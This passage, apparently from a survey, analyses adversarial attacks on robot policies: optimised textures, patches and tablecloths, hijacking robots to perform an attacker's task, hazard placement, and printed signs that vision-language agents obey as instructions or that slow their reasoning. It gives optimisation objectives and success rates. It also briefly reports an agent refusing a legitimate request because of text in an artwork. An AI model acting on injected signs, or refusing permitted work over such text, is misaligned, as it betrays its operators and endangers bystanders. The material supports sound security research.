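Attacks transfer well between fine-tuned versions of the same model. The VLA-Hijack patch made nearly all rollouts fail on three versions of OpenVLA that were not used to make it. Dai and colleagues optimised textures for a plate and a bowl on the LIBERO-Spatial version of OpenVLA, then tested them on the LIBERO-Goal version. There, 35% of rollouts failed with the plate and 61% with the bowl, compared with 42% and 71% for textures made for the LIBERO-Goal version. Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret may therefore offer little protection if the original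 model is public and the scenes are similar.

The evidence conflicts on how well textures transfer between policy families. Textures that Chen and colleagues optimised on OpenVLA raised π0.5's average failure rate from 2.8% to 32.1%. Dai and colleagues tested the same transfer on two of the same suites and found a failure rate of 5.5%, hardly higher than with noise. Their textures had to work for ten tasks and push the gripper in a set direction, which may have made transferable patterns harder to find. In both studies, textures optimised on π0 or π0.5 made more than half of OpenVLA's rollouts fail, but OpenVLA is also the policy that plain noise disturbs most easily.

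Even the attacks that transferred between policies may not work on a robot in a different workplace. The policies in these LIBERO tests learned from the same kind of demonstrations, with the same objects and camera positions, so they may share weaknesses from that data. The VLA-Hijack patch made from real-world images is the best evidence against that explanation, though it barely affected CronusVLA.

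An attacker who can't compute gradients may still find a harmful pattern by trial and error. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DMT-Attack*, used an image generator to propose natural-looking textures, tried them in rollouts and kept the ones that worked best. Across π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, the chosen textures ruined 57.9% of rollouts that would otherwise have succeeded. Random natural textures ruined 19.7%, and three older kinds of optimised patch ruined 40.2% to 44.7%. In a test on π0.5, textures chosen on five tasks ruined 34.7% of such rollouts on five other tasks.

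This attack still needs more access than an outsider would normally have. Xia and colleagues guided the search with the policy's internal attention maps and repeated rollouts. They also placed every pattern in the same corner of the image, where even a plain block of colour left OpenVLA-OFT with a success rate of only 60% on LIBERO-Object.

An attacker targeting a hosted commercial model would not have the attention maps either, and would have to rely on attacks transferring from another model or pay for enough trial runs to search without internal information. The high failure rates for OpenVLA and π0.5 make both routes worth testing, but they do not estimate how often either would succeed.

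## Experiments that isolate feedback and camera movement

A rollout can fail because an altered object misleads the robot, because the robot's earlier errors have taken it somewhere unfamiliar, or because the scene looks strange. Most robot-arm studies do not separate these causes, but two studies from late 2026 come closer. Ye and colleagues compared attacks that adjust to the robot's changing path with attacks that do not. *RefCloth* laid a patterned tablecloth under the objects and tested what happened when only one of the robot's cameras recorded the pattern.

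### Making the robot do a different task

Most attacks on robot arms aim only to make the task fail. It is harder to make the robot complete a task the attacker chooses, such as handing someone a knife instead of an apple. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attempts this on three VLA models that produce a plan before they move. GraspVLA's plan includes a box around the object to grasp, MolmoAct's is a path drawn across the image, and InstructVLA's is a subtask in words.

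The researchers first checked whether these plans control the robot. They gave GraspVLA an instruction about one object and a plan for another. The model completed the plan's task in 94.2% of rollouts and the instruction's task in none. In the other two models, the plan and the instruction had about equal influence.

To build the attack, they ran each model without a patch under both the user's instruction $I$ and the attacker's preferred instruction. They recorded the images, plans and actions. They then optimised a patch to make the model produce the attacker's plan and actions even though it received the user's instruction. If $\tilde O$ is the image with the patch and $r^*_t$ is the $t$-th token of the attacker's plan, the attack minimises

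$$-\sum_t \log P(r^*_t \mid r^*_{<t}, \tilde O, I) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{action},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{action}$ is the difference from the attacker's actions and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The targets come from the recordings and never change. The table shows how often the robot completed the attacker's task in simulation.

| What the patch was optimised to change | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA | Average |
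|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Actions | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| Plan | 49.5% | 4.0% | 69.0% | 40.9% |
| Plan and actions | 48.1% | 33.7% | 75.8% | 52.5% |

Attacks that only matched recorded actions almost never worked. Attacks that changed only the plan worked on two models but not on InstructVLA, which wrote the attacker's subtask and then repeated the same movements without completing it. A test that checked only the written plan would have counted these failures as successful attacks.

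The full attack worked almost as well on ten object layouts that the researchers had not used to build the patches (51.6%). Its effect also depended on patch size. MolmoAct mostly followed the user's instruction when the patch covered about 1.9% of the image, hardly moved at 2.6%, and increasingly carried out the attacker's task at larger sizes. A study that counted only failures of the user's task would have reported a strong attack at 2.6%, even though the attacker's task failed too.

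### Why recorded targets stop fitting

Ye and colleagues argue that fixed targets fail because the attack changes where the robot goes. Suppose the user asks for a bowl on a plate and the attacker wants it on a cabinet. In the attacker's recording, the gripper is directly above the bowl at step 40 and moves straight down. In the attacked rollout, small errors have left the gripper three centimetres to the left by that step. If the attack reproduces the recorded action exactly, the gripper misses the bowl. The attacker's errors can compound, as errors do in imitation learning.

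This could explain why, in the scene described earlier, three perturbations failed in rollouts despite having lower errors on recorded frames than a fourth, which succeeded. Ye and colleagues had optimised the three on recordings and the fourth with feedback from rollouts. During rollouts, the three took the robot further from the desired path than the fourth did. The study does not report how often such reversals happen.

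### Refreshing the targets

Their method, TRACO, replaces the recorded targets in rounds. In each round, it runs the policy $\pi$ with the user's instruction $c_{src}$ and the current perturbation $\delta$, and saves the clean image $o_i$ from each state the robot reaches. It then gives the same policy some of those clean images with the attacker's instruction $c_{tgt}$. The policy's answer is what it would do from that position if someone had openly asked for the attacker's task. That answer becomes the new target, and the method adjusts $\delta$ to reduce

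$$\ell_i(\delta) = \mathcal{D}\big(\pi(g_\delta(o_i), c_{src}),\; \pi(o_i, c_{tgt})\big),$$

where $g_\delta(o_i)$ is the image with the perturbation and $\mathcal{D}$ measures the difference between two outputs. In the example, the target at step 40 changes from "down" to "right, then down". The next round starts with a new rollout, because changing the perturbation has changed the path again.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a similar remedy for imitation learning in 2010, in which an expert labels the states that the learner reaches. Their method keeps the states from every round, while TRACO uses only those from the latest round. When Ye and colleagues also kept the old states in a test on one model, the attack success rate per rollout fell from 58.4% to 36.4%. Old states may come from paths that the current perturbation no longer produces.

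TRACO also chooses which states to work on. It compares the gripper's position with a successful rollout of the attacker's task at a series of checkpoints. If $d_k$ is the distance between the two grippers at checkpoint $k$, the attack has got as far as

$$f = \max\{j : d_k \leq 4\text{ cm for all } k \leq j\}.$$

The method splits its effort between the state at $f$, where progress stops, and the earlier states. With average losses $\bar\ell_F$ and $\bar\ell_P$ for these two groups, it minimises

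$$\tfrac12\big(\bar\ell_F^{\,2} + \bar\ell_P^{\,2}\big).$$

Squaring puts more weight on the group with the larger error. The earlier states matter because one perturbation has to work throughout the rollout, so a change that fixes the grasp can spoil the approach. When Ye and colleagues chose states at random, 21.9% of rounds reduced how far the robot got, compared with 7.7% when they used the checkpoints.

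### How much the feedback helped

The main tests used five VLA models and five pairs of LIBERO tasks. For each model and type of perturbation, the researchers ran 250 rollouts on the layouts used to build the attack. Whole-image perturbations could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255, while patches covered about 3.5% of the image. The comparison attack matched actions from recorded rollouts. An attack succeeded only if the robot completed the attacker's task.

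| Model | Whole image, recorded targets | Whole image, TRACO | Patch, recorded targets | Patch, TRACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI (design based on π0) | 54.8% | 89.2% | 56.0% | 69.6% |
| GR00T | 63.2% | 96.4% | 36.0% | 50.8% |
| LangForce | 76.4% | 89.6% | 68.8% | 69.2% |
| FAST | 11.6% | 56.8% | 48.4% | 58.8% |
| OFT (design based on OpenVLA-OFT) | 28.4% | 94.0% | 23.6% | 19.2% |
| Average | 46.9% | 85.2% | 46.6% | 53.5% |

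On new layouts, the averages rose from 43.2% to 75.9% for whole-image changes and from 46.2% to 50.6% for patches. Random noise almost never made the robot do the attacker's task.

Patches showed little or no gain. LangForce's result improved by one rollout, and OFT's fell from 59 successes to 48, a difference small enough to be due to chance. TRACO redirected OFT in 94% of rollouts with whole-image changes, so its targets were probably good enough, and the small patch may not have had enough influence over the model.

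TRACO's advantage does not come from extra computation. On PI with whole-image changes, TRACO took about 89 minutes per task to build an attack, compared with 396 for the recorded-target method, and processed about a fifth as many images. However, it required about 50 rollouts per task, which the recorded-target method does not need.

Further tests on PI added TRACO's two parts, refreshed targets and chosen states, one at a time. With whole-image changes, the success rate was 43.6% with fixed targets, 58.4% with refreshed targets, and 89.2% with refreshed targets and chosen states. With patches, the rates were 50.4%, 64.8% and 69.6%. Refreshing the targets added about 15 percentage points in both settings, which is the clearest estimate of what the attacker gains by following the robot's new path. Choosing states added 31 points for whole-image changes but only 5 for patches. Ye and colleagues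 did not test chosen states with fixed targets, so the benefit of choosing states alone is unknown.

They also compared fixed and refreshed targets on images from attacked rollouts, scoring both perturbations on the pooled images that the two had produced. The perturbation built with refreshed targets had a 30% lower average error and did better in 42 of 50 combinations of task and layout. This matches the rollout results, where it also succeeded more often. A still-image test may therefore be more useful if its frames come from attacked rollouts instead of clean ones.

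The benefit of refreshing an attack's targets also depends on what the attack tries to match. In SimplerEnv, another robot-arm simulator, refreshing the targets of the TRAP attack on InstructVLA raised the attack's success rate from 64.0% to 72.8%, and from 44.0% to 53.6% on new layouts. Refreshing lowered the success rate of an attack that matched only actions from 9.6% to 7.2% on new layouts. Rewording the user's instruction without changing its meaning cut the refreshed TRAP attack's success rate to 19.6%. When Ye and colleagues reworded instructions in LIBERO, the success rates of the whole-image attacks hardly changed.

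In simulation, Ye and colleagues applied all of these perturbations to the image after the simulator had drawn it. An attacker who only places objects could not make the whole-image changes. As in Wang, Han and colleagues' tests, the gripper never hid the patches. The results are therefore good evidence about feedback but weak evidence about physical objects, though the team also tried a printed patch on a real arm.

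### A tablecloth under the objects

The cloth in *RefCloth* is an object in the simulated scene, and the attacker controls only its pattern. It is a flat rectangle, 60 by 40 centimetres, that lies on the table, or on the floor in LIBERO-Object, which has no table. MuJoCo draws it from each camera's position, and the arm and objects hide parts of it as they move.

The researchers optimised one pattern on OpenVLA-OFT and then used it unchanged on π0 and π0.5. They took 296 images from rollouts of four LIBERO-Spatial tasks, redrew the cloth in a differentiable renderer, and looked for a pattern that changes the model's internal features as much as possible just before it outputs an action. If $z_\theta$ is the list of $m$ features with pattern $\theta$ and $z_0$ the same list with a plain cloth, the attack maximises

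$$\frac{1}{m}\lVert z_\theta - z_0\rVert_2^2,$$

minus penalties for strong or very fine patterns.

Both $z_\theta$ and $z_0$ have to come from the same renderer. In a sample of 32 scenes, simply redrawing the plain cloth in the second renderer shifted the features by 16% of their size on average. If $d$ is the change due to the pattern and $b$ is the shift due to the renderer, then comparing the redrawn pattern with MuJoCo's plain cloth gives

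$$\lVert d+b\rVert^2 = \lVert d\rVert^2 + 2d^\top b + \lVert b\rVert^2 .$$

The middle term favors patterns whose effect happens to align with the renderer's shift, a shift that will be absent in the real test. π0.5's success rate was 61.5% with patterns built that way and 49.0% with patterns that used one renderer for both.

The method also rotates, mirrors and shifts the pattern at random during optimisation, using the same change for both cameras. Much of the attack's strength depends on this step, a version of expectation over transformations. When the attack omitted it, π0.5 still succeeded in 80.5% of rollouts. Yang and colleagues' navigation attack also depended on optimising over several views.

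### Separating the cloth, the pattern and the optimisation

Any cloth changes the scene, so comparing the patterned cloth with a bare table would exaggerate the attack. *RefCloth* therefore measures success with no cloth ($O$), with a plain cloth ($P$) and with the adversarial cloth ($A$), and defines

$$D = O - P, \qquad G = P - A .$$

$D$ is the harm from adding a cloth at all, and $G$ is the further harm from its pattern. For π0, the averages over four LIBERO suites give

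$$D = 89.75 - 75.75 = 14 \quad\text{and}\quad G = 75.75 - 13.25 = 62.5$$

percentage points. $G$ still does not isolate the optimisation, because a bold pattern of any kind might confuse the robot. The researchers therefore made three random cloths that matched the optimised one in average and maximum colour change and closely matched it in how sharply neighbouring colours differ.

| Condition | π0 succeeds | π0.5 succeeds |
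|---|---|---|
| No cloth | 89.75% | 94.00% |
| Plain cloth | 75.75% | 92.75% |
| Random pattern (average of three) | 56.00% | 86.42% |
| Optimised pattern | 13.25% | 49.00% |

π0's success rate fell by 76.5 points in all. The plain cloth accounts for 14 of them, a random pattern for another 19.75, and optimisation for the remaining 42.75. For π0.5, the corresponding figures are 1.25, 6.33 and 37.42. Optimisation therefore did most of the damage to π0.5, but little more than half of the damage to π0.

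The averages don't show how much results varied between tasks. On LIBERO-Long, π0 succeeded in 79% of rollouts with no cloth, 43% with a plain cloth and 2% with the adversarial one, so nearly half of the drop came from adding a cloth. The plain cloth accounted for a larger share of the drop when X-VLA, another policy, had to place an empty cup with a two-armed robot in the RoboTwin simulator. Its success rate was 53% with no cloth, 19% with a plain cloth, 6% with a random pattern and 3% with the optimised pattern. A study that reported only the first and last of these figures would have attributed a 50-point drop to the attack, although a plain cloth could cause most of it.

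The researchers ran every condition from the same starting states, so they could compare rollouts in pairs using McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs with different outcomes. If two cloths were equally harmful, each would be the worse one in about half of those pairs. The researchers also applied Holm's correction, which makes each test stricter to account for the number of tests. In all 24 comparisons (three random cloths, two policies and four suites), the optimised cloth did significantly more harm than the random one. The largest corrected $p$ was 0.016.

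These tests show that this pattern is harmful, but another run of the optimisation may produce a weaker or stronger one. In four runs with different random seeds, $G$ for π0.5 ranged from 32.0 to 45.5 points and averaged 39.6. The 43.75 in the main results is towards the upper end of that range.

The same cloth transferred poorly to X-VLA on LIBERO, reducing its success rate only from 97.65% to 91.40%, while a cloth optimised on X-VLA itself reduced it to 20.75%. X-VLA uses a different type of image encoder from the other models, which may protect it. But the encoder can't be the whole explanation, because in one RoboTwin task, hitting a block with a hammer, X-VLA's success rate fell from 57% with a plain cloth to 2% with the original cloth.

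The team applied the same kind of control to Tex3D. They used its code to optimise a bowl against OpenVLA-OFT, then tested the bowl on other policies. π0 succeeded in 148 of 160 rollouts with the original bowl, 154 with a bowl redrawn without any adversarial change, and 151 with the optimised bowl. π0.5 succeeded in 159, 159 and 158. Chen and colleagues had found that some Tex3D textures transferred from OpenVLA to π0.5, so this result adds to the conflicting evidence on transfer between policies.

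Success rates also don't capture some of the cloth's effects. In one LIBERO-Spatial rollout, π0.5 needed 348 steps to finish with the adversarial cloth and 92 with the plain one, but both count as successes. Since rollouts ended after 400 steps, some failures may be slow attempts that ran out of time. Others were clear mistakes, as when π0.5 put milk in the basket instead of ketchup.

*RefCloth* built its pattern from recorded images alone, without any of TRACO's feedback, and still made most of π0's rollouts fail. The difference probably comes from the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants the robot to complete another task has to guide it through every stage, but almost any large error will make the original task fail. Tex3D's single-frame textures also caused many failures, which fits this explanation. Recorded images may therefore be enough to build attacks that cause failure, even when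 they work poorly for attacks that aim at a particular outcome.

### Showing the cloth to one camera at a time

The policies in *RefCloth* use two cameras, one fixed above the scene and one on the robot's wrist. To compare the effects of the two views, the researchers ran π0.5 on LIBERO-Object with the adversarial pattern in one view, both or neither. At every decision, the simulator drew the scene with and without the adversarial pattern on the cloth, keeping the robot in its current position, and the researchers chose which version each camera supplied. They ran 100 rollouts per condition, using the same starting states and the same random noise in the policy's action generator across conditions.

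| View with the adversarial pattern | Success | Drop from plain cloth |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98% | 0 points |
| Fixed camera | 88% | 10 points |
| Wrist camera | 75% | 23 points |
| Both | 34% | 64 points |

Even the smallest drop is unlikely to be chance. With the pattern in the fixed view only, 12 pairs had different outcomes, and the plain cloth did better in 11 of them. If the pattern had no effect, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be

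$$\frac{2(1+12)}{2^{12}} \approx 0.006,$$

or 0.009 after correction. The difference between the two single-camera conditions is significant too.

With the pattern in both camera views, the robot's success rate is 34%, much lower than the $0.98 \times \frac{0.88}{0.98} \times \frac{0.75}{0.98} \approx 67\%$ expected if the effects in each view were independent. In 38 cases, the robot succeeded with the pattern in either view alone but failed with it in both. One clean view often seems to be enough for the robot to correct itself, but with a real cloth it would have none, since both cameras would record the same pattern.

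The wrist camera moves, but it is also closer to the cloth, so the experiment does not show that movement is why it matters more. The cloth filled about 34% of the wrist camera's image and 12% of the fixed camera's. To separate the effect of movement from that of image area, the researchers would have to give the pattern the same area in both views, or compare a moving wrist camera with a still one at the same distance.

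The policy may also rely more on its wrist camera in general. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark that removes, delays or alters camera images during rollouts without an attacker, found that π0.5 succeeded in 43% of rollouts with only the wrist view and 2% with only the fixed view. When one camera supplied outdated images instead, the success rate was about the same whether it was the fixed camera (21%) or the wrist camera (20%). Models also differ in which camera they rely on. LaWAM, a policy that also predicts how the scene will change, succeeded in 35% of rollouts with only the fixed view and 1% with only the wrist view, so a cloth might affect it quite differently.

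*Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap in a policy called Cosmos. On tasks with a displaced fixed camera, blacking out that camera lowered success from 80.5% to 66.6%, while blacking out the wrist camera lowered it to 0.2%. The paper points out that success without a view proves the robot can manage without it, but failure may only mean that a black image disrupts the model. Likewise, if a pattern on the cloth does harm through one view, that does not prove the robot needed that view.

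The importance of each camera also changes during a task. At eight fixed moments in LIBERO-Spatial, the *RefCloth* researchers measured how much each view contributed to the change in OpenVLA-OFT's next actions. If $a_{PA}$ is the action with the plain cloth in the fixed view and the adversarial cloth in the wrist view, and the other subscripts follow the same order, the wrist view's contribution is

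$$\phi_w = \tfrac12\big[(a_{PA}-a_{PP}) + (a_{AA}-a_{AP})\big].$$

This calculation averages the effect of adding the pattern to the wrist view over both versions of the fixed view. The wrist view accounted for 85% of the change at step 10 but only 40% at step 50. Eight moments are too few to establish a general rule, but a still-image test that sampled only the start of the task would have greatly overstated the wrist view's share of the change later on.

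## Ordinary objects and written signs as attacks

*RefCloth* showed that a plain cloth can disrupt a robot without an optimised pattern. An attacker could therefore use everyday objects, such as a knife left on a bowl, or put up a sign whose words a vision-language model treats as an instruction. Neither method requires access to the model's parameters, so both might work on models that a company keeps private.

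### Putting a hazard where the gripper will go

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested VLA models in 135 LIBERO scenes, adding or moving one object in each and leaving the robot's instruction unchanged. An object in a random spot often has no effect because the arm never goes near it, so the method starts by recording the gripper's path in the original scene. It then marks the places where the gripper closes, where it travels more than 5 centimetres in 20 steps, and where it repeatedly moves up and down.

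Human annotators choose an object from a library that includes knives, forks, wine bottles, books and mugs, and place it in one of the marked regions. They run a stand-in policy to check that the object can cause the intended violation, and confirm that the task is still possible.

The method then adjusts the position for each target model. Suppose the object is a bottle at position $p_k$ and the arm misses it. The method finds $x^*$, the point on the gripper's path closest to the bottle, and moves the bottle towards it:

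$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \alpha\,\frac{x^* - p_k}{\lVert x^* - p_k \rVert_2}.$$

The step $\alpha$ is 1 centimetre, and the method halves it if the new position would make two objects overlap. To make the robot pick up a knife, the method instead sets $x^*$ to the nearest point at which the gripper closed. The search ends at the first violation or after ten rounds. The attacker has to watch the target robot move but does not need its parameters.

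### How often the robots did harm

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three types of system-level violation. A single-event violation happens at one moment, such as when the arm hits a wine bottle or the gripper closes on a knife. A cumulative violation requires repetition, such as knocking a bowl more than three times. A conditional violation requires several events in order, such as turning on a stove and then putting a book on it.

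The table shows attack success rates per rollout, with up to ten rounds of adjustment. The reported average weights ten categories of violation equally, although they range from 3 to 35 scenes. The next three columns, calculated from the category results, weight every scene equally.

| Model | Reported average | Single-event (99 scenes) | Cumulative (22 scenes) | Conditional (14 scenes) | Task completed, but unsafely |
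|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9% | 95.0% | 88.2% | 26.4% | 36.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5% | 95.0% | 89.1% | 89.3% | 46.8% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9% | 94.1% | 95.9% | 82.9% | 49.9% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6% | 95.8% | 95.0% | 87.1% | 48.1% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 96.6% | 97.7% | 85.7% | 57.6% |
| π0.5 | 95.5% | 96.6% | 96.9% | 94.3% | 63.6% |

OpenVLA and π0.5 differ by less than two percentage points on single-event violations, although the reported averages make OpenVLA look much safer. Most of the gap in the averages comes from the 14 conditional scenes, which use long tasks that OpenVLA often fails. Failing a task can prevent a violation, for example when the robot can't turn on the stove that would start a fire. If all 135 scenes are weighted equally, the averages are 86.8% for OpenVLA and 96.4% for π0.5.

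The task failure rate is a poor measure of safety here because π0.5 completed its task and also committed the violation in 63.6% of rollouts (last column). A test of object recognition could also miss the danger, since a model may identify a bottle correctly and still sweep the arm into it.

The high rates partly reflect the number of tries. When the researchers reran π0.5 in the scenes they had adjusted for it, the model committed the violation in 59.3% of single rollouts, far below 95.5%. The rate was 57.0% with the annotators' original placements. Since the search stops at the first violation, the 95.5% probably includes many rollouts that went wrong partly by chance. Repetition alone accounts for much of the effect. In five rollouts, π0 committed the violation at least once in 82.6% of the original scenes and 89.3% of the adjusted ones.

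These scenes transferred between models more reliably than the optimised textures did. Scenes adjusted for OpenVLA caused violations in 65.4% of π0.5's rollouts, slightly more than scenes adjusted for π0.5 itself. This may be because the danger depends mainly on where the gripper has to go, and every model has to reach for the same bowl.

### When a hazard is an attack

A knife on a bowl looks the same to a robot whether an attacker put it there or someone forgot to put it away. Harmful positions are more likely with an attacker, who can search for the worst one and recreate it, whereas most accidental positions are less harmful. The rates from *RedVLA* therefore estimate what a determined attacker could achieve and would overstate the risk from ordinary clutter.

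To measure how much the attacker's choice of placement matters, researchers can put the same object in random positions. Zhang and colleagues did this for π0 and found that their starting positions consistently caused more violations than random ones, while the object's orientation mattered little. Their comparison with the original scenes, where π0 committed the target violations in only 0.5% of rollouts, is less useful because many of those violations, such as picking up a knife, require the added object.

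It also matters whether a competent operator could have avoided the harm. A person controlling the arm could probably steer around a wine bottle beside its path, so hitting the bottle shows a lack of ordinary competence. Other scenes are closer to traps. In some, the knife rests on the object the robot has to pick up. In others, the method moves the target object towards the edge of the arm's reach, which may conflict with the rule that the task must remain possible.

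The researchers argue that moving only the added object leaves a safe solution available. But in one category, where the violation was heating a mug, milk or water on the stove, none of the six models completed the task in any rollout. Testing people on the tasks with the same cameras and gripper would show which scenes are fair tests. Where no safe solution exists, the right response may be to stop and ask for help, and the benchmark could count that as a success.

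Whether a hazard is accidental or deliberate matters less when fixing the robot's behaviour. A robot that recognises a knife and moves it aside first is safer against both careless people and attackers. Optimised textures are different because their dangerous patterns would hardly ever occur by accident.

### Signs that a model treats as instructions

Some robots use a vision-language model to choose a high-level action, such as "brake" or "land on the left roof", and leave the movements to other software. These models can read text in an image, but may not distinguish a sign in the scene from an instruction given by the robot's owner. Ling and colleagues used written commands to exploit this weakness in navigation agents.

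Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, developed a way to optimise such signs. Their attacker can question the target model and knows its task and standing instructions, but can't see its parameters or touch the vehicle. They tested three agents:

- a drone that has to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing
- DriveLM, which answers questions about a car's surroundings and then picks an action
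- CloudTrack, which helps a drone find a vehicle that matches a description

The first stage is choosing the words. A second language model receives a summary of the task and the attacker's goal, and proposes a short phrase. The method adds the phrase to several images in high-contrast colours, measures how often the target model gives the answer the attacker wants, and returns this score to the second model, which then proposes another phrase. This produces a list of about ten candidates.

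The second stage chooses the phrase and its colours together. Let $s$ be a sign, $g(I_i, s)$ the $i$-th image with that sign added, $p$ the agent's instructions, $f$ the target model and $y_i$ the answer the attacker wants. The method looks for

$$\max_s \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\, g(I_i, s)) = y_i\big],$$

which is the number of images on which the sign works. It samples many signs, keeps the best, and makes similar signs more likely in the next round. Appearance can be decisive. In one driving scene, a sign failed in one colour scheme and succeeded in another with the same text.

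The table gives the share of images on which each model chose the attacker's answer, counting only images that the researchers had not used to design the signs. Results on these images are the best guide to how well a sign works from a new position.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
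| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL, a smaller model with public weights, was less affected by the signs but made more mistakes when there were none. In driving, the signs raised its error rate by only 18 percentage points.

Signs designed for a single view were much less reliable. With GPT-4o, they worked on 84.35% of the landing images used to design them but on only 48.44% of new ones. Testing each sign only on the still image it was designed for would therefore have overstated the danger to a moving drone.

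### Landing decisions on images and in flight

The introduction to *CHAI* gives per-image attack success rates of 68.1% for landing, 81.8% for driving and 95.5% for tracking. The current results table for GPT-4o differs slightly on two of these, with 72.75% for landing and 92.0% for tracking. Burbano and colleagues also tested landing in AirSim. The drone chose the safe roof in every flight without a sign, but went to the unsafe one in 92% of flights with a sign.

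The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that the success rate "jumped" from 68.1% to 92% in the closed loop. The two tests differ in almost every respect, so the increase is not direct evidence that still images understate the risk.

| | Still images | AirSim |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | Not named |
| Scenes | Buildings in CARLA | Two roofs in a different virtual city |
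| Unsafe roof | Crowded with people | Covered in debris |
| Success for the attacker | The model names the unsafe roof | The drone diverts to the unsafe roof |

A model might be more willing to land on debris than on people, whatever the type of test. The paper also doesn't give the number of flights. If the 92% rate came from 11 successes in 12 flights, for example, the 95% confidence interval would extend down to 62%, below the still-image rate.

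Even if the scenes had matched, the result could depend on how often the drone queries the model. Suppose it does so three times per flight, and each answer is independently wrong 68.1% of the time. The drone would divert in 97% of flights if any wrong answer were enough to divert it, but in 76% if it followed the majority of the three answers. The same still-image score is therefore consistent with rates both above and below 92%.

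The AirSim test also involves less feedback than a usual closed-loop test. The researchers replayed the same flight path with and without the sign, so the drone's earlier decisions apparently did not affect what it saw before it chose a roof. The test still shows that a sign can keep working as altitude, angle and lighting change. To isolate the effect of flying, the researchers could record frames during the AirSim approaches, score the same model on those frames with the same sign, and compare the result with where the drone lands.

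### Plain notes and useful signs

Unoptimised notes seem less effective. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, and added one of 20 fixed notes. GPT-4o chose the attacker's action in 27.0% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. The task differs from those in *CHAI*, so the lower rate for GPT-4o doesn't measure the benefit of optimisation. The 5,670 trials come from only 63 images, each used ten times with every combination of model and command.

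When the owner's command spelled out the full sorting rule, the success rate of attacks on Gemini rose from 21.3% to 41.2%, so more detailed orders did not protect the robot. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the model had rarely overlooked where the instruction came from.

Ignoring all written text would also be dangerous, because a robot may need to follow a road worker's sign, as *CHAI* points out. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an agent using GPT-4o ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint, then refused a legitimate request because of words in a nearby artwork. A fair test should therefore include signs the agent ought to obey, because otherwise an agent that can't read would get a perfect score.

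GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are several generations behind the leading models. These rates show that the weakness exists but can't show how common it is in the models that control robots today.

### Signs that slow a decision

A sign can also cause harm without changing the robot's answer. Many vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the time this takes grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, searched for signs that make the reasoning much longer. The attacker's measure is the slowdown ratio

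$$r = \frac{L_{attack}}{L_{clean}},$$

where each $L$ is the time the model takes to answer, with and without the sign.

The signs combine several demands, such as a calculation, a moral conflict and rules about the form of the answer. The researchers recombined parts of promising signs over 15 rounds of a genetic algorithm. To avoid waiting for every long answer, they scored signs by checking only the first 32 tokens (word fragments) of the answer for words that tend to precede long reasoning. The scores correlated well with the full delay (rank correlation 0.73).

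The signs were built using Gemma3 and tested on Gemma3 and two other models. The first results column covers four signs on 3,000 new road images. The next two columns come from 100 images, and the last column comes from a printed sign in front of a stationary robot's camera.

| Model | Four signs, 3,000 images | One sign, 100 images | Random text, 100 images | Printed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
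| Gemma3 | 2.25–6.96× | 16.75× | 1.01× | 2.03× |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.81–3.11× | 3.52× | 1.04× | 2.06× |
| Kimi-VL | 1.15–2.24× | 4.54× | 0.97× | 4.74× |

Random text had almost no effect, so the content of the signs matters. On the road images, the largest slowdowns were on Gemma3, which the attacker had used to build the signs. Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* rightly calls the sevenfold slowdown a best case for the attacker. The results for Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL are more relevant to an attacker who doesn't know which model a robot uses.

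Even those depend heavily on the images and on how the times are averaged. The same sign slowed Kimi-VL by a factor of 2.24 on the large set and 4.54 on the small one. The smaller test divided one mean time by another, and a few very long answers can raise a mean considerably. Gemma3 was the least affected of the three by the printed sign, but that test used only one scene and three repeats.

The ratio is also of little use for judging danger without the time in seconds. In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds to answer with random text in the image and 47.7 seconds with an optimised sign. A car at 30 miles per hour would travel 110 metres in the first case and 640 metres in the second. Both response times are far too slow for emergency braking, so a sensible designer would leave braking to faster software. The attack is more relevant to a robot that keeps moving while a slower model plans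 its next step.

A robot that stops while it waits for an answer loses time, and one that continues its previous action may hit something. Han and colleagues suggest limiting the length of the reasoning or switching to a simpler policy when time runs out, either of which would cap the delay.

None of these experiments involved a moving robot, so they can't show whether the delay would cause a collision. A closed-loop test could, but only if simulated time keeps running while the model reasons. In a simulator that pauses for each answer, a robot that takes 48 seconds to decide would behave like one that decides at once.

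## Benchmarks and what each one tests

Most of the attack studies described so far use their own scenes, models and definitions of success, so their success rates can't be directly compared. A benchmark fixes the tasks and scoring so that different teams can compare results. Several benchmarks cover embodied agents, but they differ in what changes between a normal run and a difficult one, and not all are closed-loop.

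### Existing attacks on the same three models

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ran nine attacks against OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast in live LIBERO rollouts. SpatialVLA adds 3D position information to the image, and π0-fast is a version of π0 that outputs its actions as compressed tokens.

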